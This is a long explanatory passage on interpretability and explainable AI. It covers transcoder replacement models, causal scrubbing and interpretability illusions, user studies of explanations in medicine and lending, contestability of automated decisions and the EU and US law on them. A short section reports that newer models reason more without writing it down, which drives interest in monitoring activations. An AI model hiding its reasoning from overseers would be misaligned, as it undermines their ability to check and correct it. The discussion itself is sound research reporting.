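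The loss in performance can be large. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that replacing the activations at just one layer of a language model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

Some ways of reporting the loss hide this. Suppose a model's prediction error, the average of −ln p that goes into perplexity, is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with a rebuilt activation and 10 with the activation set to zero. A common score gives the share of the damage avoided:

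(10 − 2.5) / (10 − 2.0) = 94%

But perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 12.2. The score looks good mainly because setting an activation to zero does so much damage.

### Replacing components with readable ones

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) did measure a language model's output with part of the model replaced. It replaced the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of artificial neurons that process the activation at each position, and left attention, which moves information between positions, unchanged.

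The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLPs using a large set of patterns, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Each pattern reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. Training minimises

squared difference from the MLPs' outputs + λ × penalty for active patterns

The penalty keeps the number of active patterns small, so that a person can examine them.

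Ameisen and colleagues then ran the model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs. For an 18-layer model and a transcoder with up to 10 million patterns, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of test cases. They used only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy words, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors build up from layer to layer because a small early mistake changes the input to later layers, and the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, not on slightly wrong ones.

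A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which adds an error term to each imitation so that it matches the original MLP exactly. They also fix the attention weights at their values on that prompt. The output then always matches, but only because of the error terms, just as Steerling-8B's three parts add up because of its residual.

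The loan model shows what an error term can hide. The additive formula 0.15 + 0.5A + 0.2B gives the refused applicant 0.15 instead of 0.2. Adding a fixed correction of 0.05 makes it exact for this applicant:

| Change to the refused applicant | Loan model | Formula with fixed correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stable income | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| No missed payments | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

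The corrected formula gives the correct original score but overstates the effect of each single change by 0.1. Ameisen and colleagues test for this problem by altering patterns in the original model and comparing the results with the local model's predictions. They report that the results and predictions generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

The error terms also leave gaps in the explanation. Each explanation is a graph whose arrows show how patterns affect one another and the output. An error term can have arrows leading out of it but none leading in, so the graph does not show what produced it. Fixing the attention weights leaves a similar gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between words but not why. In one example, the model completes the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has little effect in the graph,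 and the researchers suspect it acts mainly through attention.

A transcoder can produce the right output through steps that the network doesn't use. For example, one layer of a network might work out which city a text is about, and the next might work out the country from the city. A cross-layer pattern could respond to the text at the first layer and produce both the city and the country. The graph would then show the country coming straight from the text, without the step from city to country. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small logical model where the researchers knew the true steps. The penalty for active patterns can encourage the shortcut, because one pattern that does two jobs is penalised less than two. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders that stay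 within one layer sometimes give a very different explanation of the same behaviour than cross-layer ones do.

Some researchers have gone back to studying a model's original neurons instead of training a component to imitate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the company Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This approach avoids the transcoder's shortcuts because the remaining neurons belong to the original model, but researchers still have to work out what those neurons do together.

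### Testing a stated hypothesis

Causal scrubbing, a method that researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a claim about a component without building a replacement for it. If the claim is that a component passes on only certain information, then two inputs that agree on this information should be interchangeable at that point. The test works as follows:

1. Choose an input and run the network on it.
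2. At random, choose a second input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent for this component.
3. Run the first input again, but give the component the activation it had on the second.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much worse the network does.

If the hypothesis says a component is irrelevant, any input can supply its activation.

The leaking bank network produced a value of 0.8 for applicants with a stable income but no savings and 0.9 for those with both, which let the final step predict perfectly who would repay. Suppose we hypothesize that this value conveys only whether an applicant has a stable income. If so, we can swap the values of any two applicants with stable incomes without affecting accuracy. But half the time, a saver receives 0.8 or a non-saver receives 0.9, and the prediction is wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so the hypothesis is false. If we add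 savings to the hypothesis, we can no longer swap 0.8 for 0.9, and accuracy stays at 100%.

A hypothesis can also pass because it allows few swaps. If it treats every input as different, each activation can be swapped only with itself, so nothing changes. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many swaps. The result also depends on the inputs. If everyone with a stable income in our data also had savings, every swap would be harmless, and the false hypothesis would pass.

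### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same dependence on inputs in trained networks. They trained small language models to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first layer of these models computed each bracket's nesting depth, and the second used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

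The researchers simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. They kept only the few directions along which its internal numbers varied most, grouped those numbers into clusters, or made the layer attend to only one earlier bracket. The first two methods used a sample of 1,000 training sequences, and the third used no data.

On familiar arrangements of brackets, a simplified version of the network with only four directions matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do.

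The two-number activation shows how this can happen. If the second number barely varies on familiar inputs, dropping it has almost no effect on the output there. On new inputs, it may vary a great deal and determine the answer. A method that keeps the directions that vary most in a sample cannot identify a direction that varies little there but matters on later inputs.

The simplified version that attended to a single bracket matched the original network on new arrangements. On deeper nesting, the original was about 75% accurate, and the simplified version did slightly better. A simplified network can therefore also make the original look more capable than it is.

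Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger where the model had to use one piece of information precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where many nearby clues pointed to the same answer. Such gaps are a problem for safety work, where researchers often want to know how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

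### From complete accounts to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that over the past year the team's priorities have shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

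Anthropic shifted partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Natural language autoencoders can describe activations in words, but they generate hundreds of tokens for each one. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2026, it considered them impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. Because the descriptions can be wrong, its researchers also try to confirm them by independent methods before fully trusting them.

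## Do explanations help the people who use them?

Researchers who study a network's activations can often check a doubtful description against other evidence, but most people who receive an explanation have less evidence available. A doctor may have minutes to decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis, and a refused loan applicant may see only a short list of reasons. Scientists have more time, but they usually want to learn about the world, and an explanation describes only the model.

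### Advice with and without an explanation

To test whether explanations help people who use a model's advice, researchers usually give some participants only the model's predictions and others the same predictions with explanations, then compare how many cases each group gets right. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments on classification tasks. Each effect in the table is standardised, which means it is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by how much accuracy typically varies from person to person.

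| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise it by less than one point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. Even this small effect may be an overestimate, because it was 0.28 in the experiments with the greatest risk of bias and only 0.05 in those with the least, and an effect of 0.05 could easily be chance. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could also be chance. When Haag removed five outlying results, the average stayed at about 0.10 and the remaining results varied little more than chance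 would predict, so a small effect seems to be typical.

Studies of doctors are more mixed. Of 13 studies in a 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 participants diagnosed skin cancer more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. The same people took part in both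 phases, a design Haag excluded because participants may carry over what they learned in an earlier phase.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard: whether a person and a model together do better than either does alone. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and a model 85%. The doctor reaches 78% with the model's predictions, and 80% when explanations are added. The explanations have helped, but the pair is still less accurate than the model alone.

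Berger and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. When participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the person and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a standardised effect of −0.31. When participants also learned the correct answer after each case, the estimate was +0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the studies gave this feedback and none assigned it at random, so something else about those studies may account for the difference. Feedback could plausibly help, though, because people can't learn which explanations accompany wrong predictions without knowing which predictions were wrong.

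### When the advice is wrong

An average gain in accuracy can hide how people do when the model is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether moles in photographs were cancerous. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the model was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to people's accuracy.

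| Help | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a type of explanation helped when the model was right, the more it hurt when the model was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the model more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised people's performance by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. They helped overall because the model was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would do more harm than good below about 58% accuracy.

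GPT-4V wrote explanations that fit the prediction, whether or not it was correct. In one case the model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation described the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. A dermatologist might have objected, but the participants could not have known that the description was made to fit the prediction.

The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's news article on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and that incorrect advice did not mislead them. The difficulty of the task may partly explain this. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct answers for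 wrong advice to change. When the model was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

An earlier trial tested whether explanations would expose deliberately biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray when the model was biased.

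| Help | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that difference may have been due to chance. These clinicians had the medical knowledge that the lay participants in the mole study lacked, but they still had to notice that a highlighted area was irrelevant and conclude that the model's diagnosis was unreliable. Most apparently did not.

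### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

Explanations might still help people understand how a model behaves, even if they don't improve decisions. Researchers test this by measuring simulatability, which is how well people given an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal used two versions of the test with students. In forward simulation, participants studied examples of the model's predictions and guessed its output on new inputs. They then studied the examples again with explanations and guessed again. They didn't see explanations while guessing, because an explanation of a prediction can reveal the prediction. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input and the model's prediction, with or without an explanation, and guessed what the model would predict after the input was changed.

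Hase and Bansal tested five methods, including LIME, on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. Only LIME on the table clearly improved participants' guesses of the model's output overall, by about 11 percentage points. A method based on similar examples helped in the counterfactual test, where participants guessed the output for an altered input. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask users whether an explanation was useful.

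People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see its formula. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the error.

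The explanation in this experiment was the model itself, so it was perfectly faithful. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. To catch the mistake, people had to see that the model's rule did not suit this apartment, which is a different task from learning the rule in order to predict the model's output.

Explanations may help more when people are deciding which tasks to hand over to a model. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts made predictions for money and could delegate each one to a model. Experts who first received an explanation of the model's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. For some tasks, showing the model's confidence may be enough. In visual reasoning, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted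 Decision-Making* (2026) found no significant difference among the kinds of support added to a prediction, although people who saw predicted probabilities had the highest accuracy and recovered from the most errors.

### Changing a decision or contesting it

People subject to a decision often have less control than people who receive advice, because someone else has already acted on the prediction. They can seek recourse, which means accepting the decision and looking for changes that would lead to a different one next time, or they can contest the decision because they believe it was wrong. Recourse advice to find steady work doesn't help an applicant whose employer has just confirmed a permanent job.

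Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a bank to reverse a refusal, given the bank's own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot see the future, so it adopts a rule that it will lend to anyone whose probability of repaying is above some threshold τ. The decision that follows this rule and the decision the bank actually makes can differ:

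correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here p is the true probability of repayment for people with features x, p̂ is the model's estimate of it, and x̃ is the bank's record of the applicant's features. A refusal can therefore break the bank's own rule because the model or the record is wrong. Even a refusal that follows the rule can turn away someone who would have repaid, because the features never fully determine whether someone repays.

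Applicants who receive a standard explanation usually have to combine it with common sense. Suppose a bank refuses someone earning £29,900, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved them at £30,000. The applicant might reasonably object that such similar applicants should get the same decision. If that is right, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues call the original decision "somewhere contestable", because there is an error either in the applicant's own case or in a similar one.

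A LIME explanation supports even fewer conclusions. Suppose its coefficients indicate that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. If larger loans are actually harder to repay, and LIME fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. But the refusal can still be correct, because with a threshold of 0.5, an estimated repayment probability of 0.35 and a true one of 0.3 both lead to refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for anchors, rules under which the model almost always makes the same decision for nearby inputs.

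These results assume that the applicant's common sense is right, which it may not be. Applicants aged 17 and 18 can be almost identical in every other way, yet a lender has a good reason to treat them differently. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so a bank that learns of an error on a similar applicant has little reason to reverse this decision.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

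Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank could have trained any of 100 models by the same procedure, differing only in choices such as the random seed, and 40 of them would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong about this person. If refusal is correct, 40 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong:

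chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

The bound describes the training procedure, so it doesn't mean that this refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the bank's decision was right even though 40 models would have accepted the applicant. But a bank with no reason to prefer its model to the other 99 would struggle to defend the refusal as more than chance. The argument also assumes that the bank recorded the applicant's features correctly.

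Applicants can also use errors in those features as evidence. If the bank's record shows no stable income and the applicant can prove otherwise, the loan model would approve the corrected application. The bank could reject this argument only by doubting its own model. To find such errors, applicants need to see their records and to run the model on corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

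People can also contest a decision with relevant information that the model never used. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant without a stable income might have large savings. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible model with extra features makes no more wrong decisions on average than the best possible model without them. In practice, the bank has no model that includes savings, so the applicant has to argue that the savings change the probability of repayment enough to reverse the decision, and the two sides end up negotiating.

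All of this would burden the bank, which would have to train many acceptable models, risk exposing business secrets through queries, and read whatever applicants send. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision maker cannot support people who want to contest a decision, it may be questionable whether a machine should make that decision.

### What a counterfactual can still prove

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give counterfactuals a larger role, partly because they ask only whether the information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. Huang and Grote also consider moral and legal objections, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set aside.

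Counterfactual explanations are most clearly useful for challenging discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to demand a review, even if other changes would also have led to an interview. Because this is a fact about how the model treated the applicant, the applicant doesn't need to prove anything about the model's errors elsewhere. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, lost job opportunities after employers used personality tests to screen him. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had affected the result and had little bearing on the work.

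Sometimes a person's own knowledge lets them use an ordinary counterfactual to object to a prediction. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient but would not have done so if he ate meat. The link between a vegan diet and fatigue makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the link probably doesn't apply to him. He can raise this objection only if he knows about his condition and how it and his diet affect his iron levels.

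Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find simple mistakes in an applicant's records. If a bank has miscalculated someone's debt-to-income ratio, a counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing applicants their records would be easier and would catch more errors.

The main difficulty is choosing which counterfactuals to provide. A counterfactual that exposes discrimination rarely helps the applicant do better next time. Changing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. An employer's model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. The employer also has an interest in choosing counterfactuals that reveal nothing embarrassing.

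Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. The limit is needed because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Their proposal resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Both proposals would let people test their suspicions, which they cannot do with a single explanation chosen by the decision maker.

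### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, Article 22 generally gives people the right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the decision. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score can count as one if a lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in a non-binding recital, but Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

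The Court clarified this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that sending them a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could meet this requirement by telling a person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

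Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly, arguing that it already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence, since they may state their view, inspect their data and expect the decision maker to minimise errors. The ruling in C-203/22 did not go that far. It settled what companies must explain, but a person might receive an adequate explanation without learning that half of all equally good models would have approved them.

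Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with significant adverse effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems, so the amended timetable is worth checking before relying on Article 86.

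In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that this duty applies however complex a lender's algorithms are. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty does not depend on any circular. Under separate credit reporting rules, applicants refused on the basis of a credit report can obtain a copy and dispute errors in it.

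### Explanations as scientific evidence

A scientist with an accurate model and a faithful explanation can still draw the wrong conclusion about nature. Oh and Jin argue that better methods cannot remove this risk, and they support their argument with three increasingly difficult cases.

The easiest case involves neural networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted cloudy areas in the lungs but also the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between an infected and an uninfected patient's image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the markers. They had learned to do so because the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps did not distinguish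 the markers from signs of disease, so researchers needed to know what radiologists look for and where the images had come from.

Testing at new hospitals exposed this flaw, but it would not expose a flaw that is the same everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones when they are X-rayed. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease would then make identical predictions at every hospital, so no accuracy test could distinguish them. Researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture. They could create one by adding signs of disease to a healthy patient's X-ray without changing the posture, or they could find a ward where staff position every patient the same way. Either approach requires knowledge that is not in the model or its explanation.

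The hardest case is a model that is right about every possible input and uses no spurious feature. Suppose the loan model's scores were exactly the true probabilities of repayment. One program might compute them with the formula, and another might look them up in a four-row table. Faithful accounts of how the two programs work would differ, and at most one could match how people come to repay their loans. A scientist who happened to study the matching program would reach a true conclusion by luck, because the same tests would have supported the other program equally well.

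Scientists can build causal knowledge into a model so that it has to represent the process in nature. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world. But the scientists supplied that structure, so the explanation has not discovered it. Below the level they specified, the model can still compute each step differently from how it happens in nature.

The remaining claim is about how nature might work. Oh and Jin think even this needs support from outside the model, such as an established theory, evidence from a similar, well-understood system, or an experiment that could test it. A biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug could use attributions to decide which genes to test first. If a larger share of those genes affect the drug than of genes chosen by simpler methods, the explanations have saved laboratory time, and the experiments provide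 the evidence about biology.
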